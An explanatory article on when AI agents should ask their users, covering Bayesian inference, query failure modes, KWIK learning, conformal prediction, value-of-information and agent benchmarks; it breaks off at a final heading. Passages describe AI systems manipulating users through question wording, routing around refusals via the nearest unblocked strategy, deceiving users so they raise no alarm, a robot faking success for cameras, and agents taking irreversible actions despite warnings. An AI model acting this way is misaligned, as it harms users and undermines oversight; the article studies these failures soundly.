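# Asking the user in value alignment: the burden of queries, the reliability of answers, and manipulation through questions

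## Why a learning system would ask its user, and what can go wrong

Value alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. One of its simplest proposals is that a system should ask its user when it is unsure what she wants. A query here means any request by a system for its user's input about the goal, a choice between options, or permission to act. Queries are useful because the user usually knows things about her own wishes that the system can't infer from a one-line instruction, however much it computes. But queries take up her time, she may answer them wrongly, and being asked can change what she wants or influence her answer.

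### What an instruction leaves open

Suppose a project manager tells an AI agent (a program that can act on a computer, here by moving and deleting files) to tidy a folder that she shares with five colleagues. Many of its roughly 3,000 files are duplicates. Others include old drafts, a signed contract, a colleague's interview recordings, and a spreadsheet called "temp" that somebody's monthly report still draws data from. "Tidy" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete any files, and if so, which ones. The manager had a cleaner folder in mind, but many different folders would fit her instruction.

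A more extreme case comes from *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, an explanatory article on Arbital, a website where the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking about alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human-like range. In the example, an agent is ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink. It could paint everything pink to be sure of covering whatever might count as a car, or use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. Showing it an example helps less than one would hope. If someone held a picture of a pink car in front of its webcam and said "do this", the agent might try to produce more pink pixels or more pictures of cars.

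The same trouble appears when a system learns a concept from labelled data. In another of Arbital's examples, every photograph of a camouflaged tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest on a cloudy one. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "brighter pixels" all separate the two sets perfectly, and "brighter pixels" is the simplest. The proposed remedy is for the system to notice that several fairly simple concepts fit and ask the user which one she meant.

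The example of the pink cars can seem contrived, because a present-day language model has learned enough about human habits that it probably wouldn't paint the trees. The example of the folder is a better guide, because sensible managers disagree about old drafts and so common sense doesn't settle what to do.

### Inferring what the user wants

The usual formal treatment represents the user's wishes by a reward function, a numerical description of how good outcomes are, and assumes that the system does not know it. The system keeps several candidate reward functions, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. Her instruction is evidence, and so are her past behaviour, her corrections and her answers. The rule for revising is Bayes' theorem:

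P(R | e) = P(e | R) × P(R) / P(e)

Here R is a candidate reward function and e is a piece of evidence. P(R) is the probability of R before the evidence is considered, and P(e | R) is the probability of the evidence if R is the true reward function.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is considering two candidates for the folder. The first rewards a small folder, and the second rewards an orderly folder from which nothing has gone missing. The agent starts at 50 per cent for each, then finds that the manager deleted a batch of her own duplicates last month. It puts the chance of that at 0.8 if she wants a small folder and 0.4 if she wants an orderly one. The first candidate rises to two thirds, which is too uncertain to justify deleting a colleague's recordings. So the agent asks whether it may delete files, and she replies, "Please don't delete anything." If the chance of that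 reply is 0.02 under the first candidate and 0.6 under the second, the second rises from one third to about 94 per cent, a much larger shift than the one caused by her earlier deletions.

The 0.02 and the 0.6 come from the response model, the system's assumption about how a user's answers depend on what she wants. If the manager types the first thing that comes to mind when she is busy, the same sentence should move the probabilities much less, and an agent that overestimates how carefully she answers will become confident without good reason.

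### Asking, compared with the alternatives

An agent that is unsure what the manager wants can ask her, act on the most probable reading of her request, or refuse the task. It can also choose an action that is tolerable under every reading, such as moving doubtful files to an archive where anyone can retrieve them. Of these options, only asking can give the agent new information about what she wants before it acts. But asking takes up her attention, and whether the answer justifies that depends on what decision theorists call the value of information.

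OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, combines these options. It advises a model facing an unclear request to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. For agents that act in the world, it advises more caution, to limit the irreversible effects of a misunderstanding. In an example similar to the shared folder, a user asks the assistant to clean up her email and delete old promotional messages. In the recommended reply, the assistant proposes archiving the messages and showing her a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any, then asks whether that sounds right. The *Model Spec* also discourages trivial questions and tells the model to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person. These passages are from the October 2025 edition; OpenAI's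 *Model Release Notes* record a further revision in August 2026.

Queries come in three kinds, all familiar from everyday life. The first is a clarifying question about what someone wants, as when a baker taking an order for a birthday cake asks whether any guest has a nut allergy. The second is a comparison between options, as when an optician swaps one lens for another and asks which is clearer. The third is an approval request, as when a mechanic finds worn brakes during a routine service and calls the owner before replacing them.

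In the folder example, the clarifying question might be whether tidying includes deleting. The comparison might show two layouts, and the manager could choose between them without being able to state the rule behind her preference. The approval request might be, "May I delete these 212 files?" By then the agent has already chosen what to propose, and she sees only that proposal.

### Task-directed AI

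Yudkowsky's worries about querying grew out of the hope that an AI limited to specific tasks would be easier to make safe. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a hypothetical system that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Building a safe sovereign seems to require giving it something like a complete account of human values, whereas a genie needs only a safe way to do its current task and can consult the user before and during the work.

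According to Arbital, that last advantage depends on an ambiguous situation arising and on the system identifying it as ambiguous. Much of the rest of the plan depends on the same ability. Yudkowsky wanted such a system to avoid large effects in general and to check with the user about any it still expected to cause. It should also ask before acquiring new resources or developing new technology.

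In the discussion beneath the page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that literally asking the user adds much safety. He argued that for any genie that consults a human, one could build a second genie that consults her only occasionally and otherwise acts on predictions of her answers. Unless it predicts wrongly, the second genie fails catastrophically only where the first would have failed too. It also needs far less human time, because the first genie involves a person in every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Christiano granted that the second genie would make mistakes, but he expected most of them to be harmless, since predicting that users will not order their own deaths doesn't require a subtle understanding of human values.

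Yudkowsky disagreed. He thought it would be much easier to build a system that avoids needless effects and reports the large ones, even if this leads to some pointless checks, than one that predicts what people would call harm so well that nobody needs to check its predictions. He also expected a system driven by predicted approval to find proposals that the user would approve by mistake and that would kill her.

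The two did not settle the matter, which depends largely on the empirical question of how well machines can learn to predict people. But Christiano's argument raises a problem for both sides, because a predicted answer has the same faults as the real one. If the manager would wrongly approve deleting the recordings, a system that perfectly predicts her approval would delete them too, without asking her.

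### Eight ways for a query to fail

Yudkowsky listed eight generic issues with the idea that an advanced agent will check things with its user. He used three labels. Potentially Bad is what the system flags, a flag being its internal mark that something may be bad or ambiguous and should go to the user. Actually Bad is what is in fact bad. Considered Bad is what the user says is bad when the system asks her. Querying works to the extent that everything Actually Bad gets a flag and the user then considers it bad. Rearranged to follow a single query from start to finish, the eight issues are these:

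| Stage | What may go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Flagging | The Potentially Bad things do not include everything that is Actually Bad. |
| Choosing | The system flags so much, and ranks it so poorly, that the user never reaches the Actually Bad items. |
| Phrasing | The system cannot convey what it flagged, or why. |
| Phrasing | In trying to communicate well, the system starts to optimise the user. |
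| Answering | The matter is too inscrutable for any explanation to help. |
| Answering | The user cannot reliably tell which Potentially Bad things are Actually Bad. |
| Learning | The system seeks out things that are Actually Bad but that the user does not consider bad. |
| Learning | The system works towards the user raising no alarm, and ends up deceiving her. |

Suppose the agent asks the manager about every file in the folder that nobody has opened for two years or that has no copy elsewhere. It will ask about the contract and the recordings, but it will miss the spreadsheet called "temp", which a program opened last week and which has an identical copy in another directory. Deleting that spreadsheet will break the monthly report. Because the agent never asks the manager about it, her good judgment can't prevent the mistake.

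Flagging more items helps only if the agent can also rank them, and ranking requires some of the judgement that the agent lacks and asks the user to supply. If the agent flags every file that any other person or program has ever touched, the list will include "temp" and 1,400 others, and the manager will look at perhaps twenty. Yudkowsky illustrates the same problem on a larger scale with a case in which, one time in ten, an Actually Bad item is not among the top 1,000 that the user can check.

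The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Delete 212 obsolete files?" steers the manager towards yes by calling the files obsolete. "Delete 212 files that nobody has opened for two years, nine of which exist nowhere else?" gives the manager information to weigh. An agent might choose the first wording because it does not know which detail matters. It might also choose it because short, confident requests have tended to get a quick yes, and that is the beginning of optimising the user. This can happen even when the agent's goal is well-meant. Arbital lists as an open problem how to explain things to programmers without putting them "inside an argmax", that is, inside a search for the highest-scoring explanation, because the explanation that leaves someone most satisfied need not be the most accurate one.

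Even a fair question can go to someone who cannot answer it. The manager knows her own drafts, but she has never heard the interview recordings. She assumes that somebody transcribed them and approves the deletion, not realizing that it is Actually Bad. Sometimes the system cannot explain the problem well enough for the user to judge it. Yudkowsky's example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo trying to tell a human why a move might be bad. If the user can only trust the system blindly, he argued, one might as well tell it not to do Potentially Bad things and skip the pointless check. That seems right for purely factual questions. It is less clear when the answer also depends on how much risk the user is willing to take, because she may know that without following the analysis.

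The last stage can go wrong even after the user has answered correctly. Suppose the manager refuses to let the agent delete some drafts, and the agent learns to avoid similar deletions. It still has a reason to shrink the folder, so it moves the drafts to an archive that automatically deletes its contents after thirty days. Yudkowsky calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Each refusal removes a set of Considered Bad actions from the agent's search, but the remaining actions may still include Actually Bad ones that don't resemble anything she has refused. This can happen without the agent intending to get around her refusals.

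A related failure is that the agent may learn the wrong goal. In an example from Arbital, one person shows strawberries to an AI while a second presses a button whenever the object really is a strawberry. "Strawberries" and "events that make the second person press the button" fit the training examples equally well. An agent that learns the button-press goal has a reason to study the person instead of the fruit. In the folder example, the corresponding goal is a manager who does not object, and one way to achieve that is to keep her from noticing what is gone. Formal work on learners that benefit from steering the answer starts from this problem.

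### Assistants that already ask

Yudkowsky was writing about advanced systems that did not exist, but ordinary software now sends its users queries of all three kinds. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, its Claude models stop for the user when they need permission to use a tool, for instance to delete files, and when they have clarifying questions. The clarifying questions are multiple choice and come one to four at a time, each with two to four options. The options can include small mock-ups where a visual comparison helps, as with layouts or colour schemes.

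Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default it asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs a command that needs the network. It also always asks before calling an outside tool that is labeled destructive. The tool supplies that label, so this safeguard depends on the label being accurate.

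Both companies also let a model stand in for the user. OpenAI offers a reviewer agent as an option. Anthropic goes further by starting interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, in "auto mode" by default. This mode has a second model review actions and nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The reviewer resembles Christiano's twin, but it looks for actions that go beyond the request or seem to come from hostile content, and does not try to predict what a particular user would say. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

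## Recognising what needs to be asked

A user can prevent a mistake only if the system asks her about it first, so the manager in the folder example could not save the spreadsheet called "temp".

### Missed flags and needless flags

A missed flag is a file the agent should have asked about but didn't, and a needless flag is one it asked about but could safely have decided alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 3,000 files include 30 whose loss would do real harm. The agent gives every file a risk score from 0 to 100 and asks about those that score above some cut-off.

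| Cut-off | Files flagged | Missed flags | Needless flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 60 | 12 | 42 |
| 50 | 600 | 2 | 572 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,370 |

Lowering the cut-off only adds files to the list, so there are fewer missed flags and more needless ones. Raising it does the reverse. The agent can reduce both errors at once only by scoring the files better, for instance by checking whether any program reads them. The best cut-off depends on how much harm a missed flag does and how much of the manager's time a needless one takes.

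### Several concepts that fit the same data

A system sometimes fails to flag a question for the user because it doesn't realise that its training examples have more than one reading. Yudkowsky called this inductive ambiguity, and the standard example is his set of photographs in which tanks appear only in sunshine. People in AI often tell the story as true, but it probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation on gwern.net.

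A learner can ask many questions about such data without asking the one that matters. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples the user should label, often the ones it finds most ambiguous. Arbital's *inductive ambiguity* describes what might happen with the tanks. The learner adopts brightness first because it is the simplest concept, and is then unsure only how bright a picture has to be. It generates random fields of pixels at medium brightness and asks whether each one is a tank. The user says no every time, and the learner concludes that tanks appear only in very bright pictures. A photograph of a tank under cloud would expose the mistake, but the learner has no reason to request one.

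Active learning is known for "weird" questions of this sort, according to *Reliable prediction*, a short article on predicting human answers. Drawing the questions from a realistic source is a partial remedy. If the learner had to ask about plausible photographs, a tank on a cloudy day would probably come up eventually.

Arbital also suggests ways to search for a second concept directly. The designers could block the concept the system has already learned, retrain the system, and see whether a different concept also separates the data. They could also generate random examples of the learned concept and test whether a program can distinguish them from the real training examples. Random bright pictures look nothing like photographs of tanks, so the test would show that "bright" leaves something out.

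They could also have the system consider narrower concepts. In a number example from Arbital, 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "Odd numbers" fits, but so do "odd numbers between 3 and 19" and "primes between 3 and 19". A learner that kept all three would accept 7 without asking. It would ask about 9 and 23, because each fits some of the three concepts but not all. These were only suggestions. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman later announced that their company, Aligned AI, had software that identified such ambiguities automatically, but left the technical details to a forthcoming paper.

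The problem does occur, whether or not the tank story is true. A commenter on Arbital passed on a case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn, whose team had trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot instead held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. "In the slot" and "looks to the cameras as if it is in the slot" had fitted the training examples equally well. The team apparently fixed this by giving the robot data on the position of its joints, but only after a person had noticed the ambiguity.

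Christiano doubted that noticing what to ask was the hard part. In a comment on the tank example, he argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two proposed ways of classifying a new image. He thought the question was whether the system would be motivated to ask. Some results from recent tests of language-model agents support his view.

### Learners that must say "I don't know"

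If the system can list the possible rules in advance, there is an exact method for deciding when to ask. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a type of learner that may decline to answer but may almost never answer wrongly. The title gives the method its usual name, KWIK learning. It works as follows:

1. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, H, and assumes that the correct rule is among them.
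2. When a new case arrives, it works out what each surviving rule implies.
3. If the surviving rules all agree, it gives that answer. A wrong answer counts as failure of the whole run.
4. If they disagree, it outputs "I don't know", sees the correct answer, and discards every rule that implied something else.

Suppose the agent considers four rules for the folder. It may delete any duplicate, only duplicates that nobody has opened for a year, only the manager's own duplicates, or nothing at all. The first file is one of the manager's own duplicates, unopened for more than a year. Three rules permit deletion and one forbids it, so the agent asks. She says yes, which eliminates "nothing at all". The second file is a colleague's duplicate, unopened for two years. Two of the remaining rules permit deletion and the third forbids it, so the agent asks again. She says no, which leaves only "the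 manager's own duplicates", so the agent never needs to ask again.

Each time the learner says "I don't know", the answer it receives eliminates at least one candidate rule, so a learner that starts with |H| rules asks at most |H| − 1 questions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron always starts a fight unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. Ten patrons can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" on at most 89 nights, whatever order the groups arrive in.

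This guarantee requires H to be finite and the answers to be error-free. If the answers are noisy, the learner has to average over many of them. To estimate a single probability to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, the method of Li and colleagues uses about (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ) answers. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is 185 answers. If the learner could observe the probability directly, it would need only one.

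Forbidding mistakes can also greatly increase the number of questions a learner must ask. Suppose the correct rule is a combination of yes-or-no conditions, such as "a duplicate, and old, and not shared", drawn from n possible conditions. A learner that may guess will make at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that must never guess wrongly may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 conditions, this is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million questions.

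A more basic difficulty is that the correct rule may not be in H. Suppose the manager created "temp" herself. The surviving rule then lets the agent delete it as her own duplicate, and the agent does so without asking. The correct rule was something like "my own duplicates, unless something depends on them", which was not in H. The limit on the number of questions still holds in such a case, but the guarantee of accuracy doesn't. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, raises the same objection. It argues that the real world is too complicated to be one of the hypotheses a system considers, and that the method works only for very simple sets of hypotheses.

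MIRI was trying to weaken the assumption. Let P(f) be the probability that an ideally informed observer would give to a rule f, and let Q(f) be the probability that the system gives it. The proposed condition was

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every rule f.

With k = 100, the system may underrate the correct rule by up to a hundredfold but must not exclude it. Early results suggested that, in at least some kinds of learning, a system could do fairly well under this condition and avoid catastrophic behaviour. This improves on requiring the correct rule to be on a short list, but it still doesn't help an agent that has never thought of a dependent spreadsheet.

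### Asking when more than one option survives

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many of a model's options to keep. If more than one remains, the system asks the user. The method needs no list of possible rules and works with any model that assigns probabilities to a set of options, however poor those probabilities are.

Suppose the agent has 99 past files and knows whether the manager wanted each one archived, deleted or left alone. For each of these calibration cases, the agent calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability it gave the correct option, so a high score means the correct option seemed unlikely. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, say 10 per cent. The agent sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − α), which is the 90th. If that score is 0.85, then for every new file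 the agent keeps each option with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

For one new file, the probabilities are 0.93 for archiving, 0.05 for deleting and 0.02 for leaving it alone. Only archiving remains an option, so the agent archives the file. For another file, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Archiving and deleting both remain options, so the agent asks the user.

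The surviving set is guaranteed to contain the correct option with probability at least 1 − α. If the new file comes from the same source as the 99 calibration files, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of landing in the lowest 90 places, and whenever it does, the correct option survives.

The designer can choose a stricter α, but the agent will then ask more questions. At 1 per cent, the agent has to use the highest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.96, the agent keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.04, so it now asks about the first file too.

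The 90 per cent is an average over all files. If 3 per cent of the files are irreplaceable, the agent could be confidently wrong about every one of them without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the new cases differ from the old ones, as they would if the manager used the agent on another team's folder.

In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind applied this method to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposed several possible next steps and gave each a probability, and the robot asked for help when the method left more than one option. For example, when the robot was told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there was a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it asked which bowl to use. KnowNo was an early demonstration that a rule for asking can have a proven error rate even when it relies on a language model's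 unreliable confidence. The method is harder to apply to current software agents, which rarely choose from a short list and often work on tasks unlike any in a calibration set.

### When mistakes cannot be undone

Even a small error rate is dangerous over a long series of irreversible actions. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

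In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell modelled this problem with an agent that either acts or asks a mentor at each step. The agent aims to maximise the probability of getting through every step without catastrophe. The researchers first proved that, in general, any agent either keeps asking at a steady rate for ever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

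They then also assumed that the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by standard methods, and that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm that asks on a smaller and smaller share of steps as the task gets longer, with that share falling towards zero, while its safety approaches the mentor's. The total number of questions may still keep growing. The theorem guarantees safety only relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor may be no safer than she is.

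### Requirements that users never state

Users leave some wishes unstated because they assume the task can't be done without fulfilling them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which she wants to see, but she mentions neither because she thinks every route includes both. The agent can also plan routes by metro, and it sends her underground. Similarly, the manager might assume that every deleted file stays in the recycle bin for a month, while the agent uses a command that skips the bin.

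The proposed method starts from a range of models of what the user might believe about the task. In each model, it looks for bottlenecks, which are states that every path to the goal must pass through. A user with those beliefs would think these states too obvious to mention. If the agent can find a plan that visits all the bottlenecks, it follows the plan and asks nothing. If it can't, it asks whether the user cares about the ones it would have to miss, beginning with those that no plan can reach. Tulli and colleagues proved that this order minimises the expected number of questions if the user always answers correctly.

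In simulated mazes with 64 positions, the method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for an agent that asked about every bottleneck. In another layout, both agents needed 3.2. The researchers also showed 54 participants a robot that asked one targeted question and a robot that asked exhaustively (22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and five in an office scenario). Of the participants, 68.5 per cent said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question. This shows a preference for fewer questions, but it doesn't show that the robot found what the participants had left unsaid. Participants also chose the answer that matched the best way of doing the task only 68.1 per cent of the time, so the assumption that users answer correctly looks optimistic.

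### Whether language-model agents ask when they should

Language-model agents generally ask questions without such a method. They ask when their training and instructions lead them to, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups measured how well this works. ClarifyMT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations with simulated users, found that the ten models it covered tended to answer before they had the information they needed.

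Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks in *LHAW*. They took tasks that agents could already do, at least in part, from three existing benchmarks covering tool use, office work and code repair. They made 285 altered tasks by removing one or two details from the instructions, such as which file to use or what counted as a top customer. They then ran agents on each altered task to find out whether the missing details mattered. Every trial failed on 121 of the tasks, results varied on 94, and agents reliably worked out the missing details on 70. The researchers then let five models question a simulated user, another language model that knew the missing details and told the agent to use its best judgement about anything else.

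The models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. The table gives the share of trials in which each model asked at least one.

| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

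These results show both errors. Agents could reliably infer the missing detail in 20 of the 100 tool-use tasks, so GPT-5.2, which asked in 97 per cent of trials, must have asked many needless questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in code repair, although 31 of those 100 tasks had not been solved in any trial without the missing detail. But a low rate of asking isn't always a fault. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 per cent of the code-repair tasks without asking, more than any other model, presumably because it could often find the answer in the code.

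Asking helped most models considerably. On the tool-use tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded 47 per cent of the time without questions, 78 per cent with them, and 100 per cent when it had the full instructions. Pu and colleagues also found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be more dangerous than a missing one. Agents often made a confident wrong guess about the vague phrase, whereas an obvious gap could prompt them to ask. One would expect this from inductive ambiguity, since an agent that already has a plausible reading of an instruction has little reason to look for another.

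A sentence about the user was enough to change Sonnet 4.5's threshold for asking questions. When the instructions described the user as waiting to answer questions, the model asked 266 questions over 300 trials, and asking raised its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points. When they described her as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions, and asking raised its progress by 16.7 points.

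*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a version with a single change that means it should stop, such as contradictory instructions or the failure of a necessary tool. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Because a refusal counts as a correct stop just as a question does, the test measures whether agents recognise a problem more than whether they ask good questions. Language models generated the tasks, though three human reviewers each judged at least 94 per cent of a sample to be well designed.

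None of the 17 models got 60 per cent of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 59.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4 per cent. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should have acted, but stopped in only 59.1 per cent of those where they should have stopped. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, at 91.7 per cent against 43.6 per cent. Only Opus 4.7 was better at stopping than at acting. The models were no more likely to stop when a task involved changing something than when it only involved writing a report.

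Being good at the tasks didn't make a model better at knowing when to stop. Within each model, success on one version of a pair had only a very slight, negative correlation with success on the other. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated bank account didn't hold enough money.

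In some of the tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. Liu and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent, but the agent carried on. This evidence favours Christiano. A better search for ambiguities would not have helped an agent that already had the warning, though it might still help the manager's agent, which had no warning about "temp".

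## Weighing a question against the user's time

An agent that notices an ambiguity must still decide whether to ask the user about it. The manager would happily take ten seconds to save a signed contract, but she would not answer 1,400 questions about duplicates. A standard approach from decision theory is to estimate how much better the agent's action would be, on average, if it heard her answer first, and to compare that improvement with the burden of answering.

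### The decision rule

Without an answer, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value:

V(now) = max over actions a of Σ P(R) × R(a)

As before, R is a candidate reward function and P(R) is its probability. R(a) is how good action a would be if R were the true reward function, and the sum runs over all the candidates.

If the agent asks a question and hears the answer y, it revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem and chooses again:

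V(y) = max over actions a of Σ P(R | y) × R(a)

It can't know in advance which answer it will hear, so it weights each one by its probability. The value of information is the expected improvement:

VoI = Σ P(y) × V(y) − V(now)

The agent should ask a question if its value of information (VoI) exceeds the attention cost, c. If it has several questions to choose from, it asks the one whose VoI exceeds its cost by the most, then repeats the calculation.

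As long as the agent's probabilities are right, VoI is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. VoI is zero when every possible answer would lead to the same action. If an agent would archive the old drafts whatever the manager said, it has no reason to ask her, however unsure it is of her opinion.

The idea of weighing the value of information against the burden of getting it comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is an early treatment of this trade-off in software, where the benefit of asking has to outweigh the disruption to the user.

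### A worked example

Suppose the agent has to arrange the folder either by client or by year. From the manager's other folders, the agent estimates a 0.8 chance that she wants it arranged by client. The right layout would save her 10 minutes, while the wrong one would lose her 20, because she would have to work out what had happened and get it undone.

If the agent arranges the folder by client without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 minutes. Arranging it by year has an expected value of −14 minutes, so arranging it by client is the better choice without asking. If the manager always answers correctly, asking lets the agent choose the right layout every time, which is worth 10 minutes. The question is therefore worth 10 − 4 = 6 minutes, and the agent should ask it if answering takes her less time than that.

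Now suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever layout she wants. She will say "by client" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The agent can then be 97 per cent sure that she means it, and acting on that answer is worth about 9.2 minutes. She will say "by year" with probability 0.26. The agent can then be only 69 per cent sure, because it started out expecting the opposite, and acting on that answer is worth about 0.8 minutes. The weighted average over both answers is 7 minutes, so the question is now worth 3 minutes.

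| Wrong answers | Expected value after asking | What the question is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 6 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 0 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 |

At an error rate of 20 per cent, the answer "by year" leaves the agent undecided between the two layouts, so it does no better than if it had never asked. Above 20 per cent, it should ignore the answer, but it will do so only if it knows how unreliable she is. If it assumes 10 per cent when the true figure is 30, it will follow every answer and average 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 minute. That is 3 minutes worse than not asking, before counting the time she spent answering. Only data can show whether real users are this unreliable, and their error rates vary with the kind of question.

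### The rule as a threshold on error

In this example, a right choice and a wrong one are always 30 minutes apart, so the expected value is 10 minus 30 times the chance of error. Asking pays when 30 × (error without asking − error of the answer) is greater than the cost. Dividing by 30 gives a simpler form:

error without asking > cost / 30 + error rate of the answer

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) proved a condition of this form in *CAPTURE* for agents that remember a user's preferences over weeks. When such an agent reads a sentence that contradicts what it remembers, it has to decide whether the user has changed her mind or an attacker has planted the sentence in a document. Hossain and colleagues count every mistake as a loss of 1, so the losses in the folder example have to be divided by 30 to match. A question that takes the manager a minute and a half then counts as a loss of 0.05.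 The agent should ask if 10 per cent of answers are wrong, because 0.2 is more than 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, but not if 16 per cent are wrong, because 0.2 is less than 0.05 + 0.16 = 0.21.

The proof assumes that all mistakes are equally bad and that the answer is equally likely to be wrong whatever the truth is. An agent deciding whether to delete a contract needs the full calculation rather than this shortcut, since deleting it wrongly is far worse than keeping it wrongly. Hossain and colleagues also point out that their argument is close to circular, because they define a genuine change of mind partly as one that the user confirms, which makes her answer accurate almost by definition.

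The system they built doesn't calculate this threshold. It spreads its probability over six possible responses to the new sentence, such as keeping the old belief, revising it or asking the user. It then checks whether the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, exceeds 1.24. That is roughly the entropy of three and a half equally likely options. The researchers picked this number so that the system would ask at most once in twelve interactions. The limit controls how often the system asks, but it doesn't take into account what any answer is worth.

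### Getting the numbers from a language model

A real agent has no table of probabilities to start from. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model supply them, in these steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each of the things the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions that have a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply if she wanted each of those things.
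4. It imagines each reply in turn and estimates the probabilities again, and the agent works out how good its best action would then be.
5. The agent asks the question with the largest surplus over its cost, or acts if no question has one.

Dong and colleagues describe the decision whether to ask the user as a balance of ambiguity, risk and cognitive load. In their formula, ambiguity is the spread of the probabilities, risk is the difference between good and bad outcomes, and cognitive load is the burden each question puts on the user.

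An agent that considers the stakes stops asking at a different point from one that waits for a fixed level of confidence. In one test, the agent guessed an animal for a reward of 1 or diagnosed a patient for a reward of 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In one animal game, the agent that considered the stakes correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, when it was only 55 per cent confident. An agent that had to be 90 per cent confident asked 17 questions to reach the same answer. In one diagnosis, the 90 per cent agent stopped after nine questions and was wrong, while the agent that considered the stakes asked 13 and settled on a different illness.

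Across 20 combinations of task, model and penalty per question, the method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18. But it did badly when the penalty was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both guessing games, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 an agent would have scored by asking nothing. An exact calculation should never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model had probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was reasonably accurate for animals but less so for illnesses, where mistakes mattered more.

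### Choosing questions by information gain

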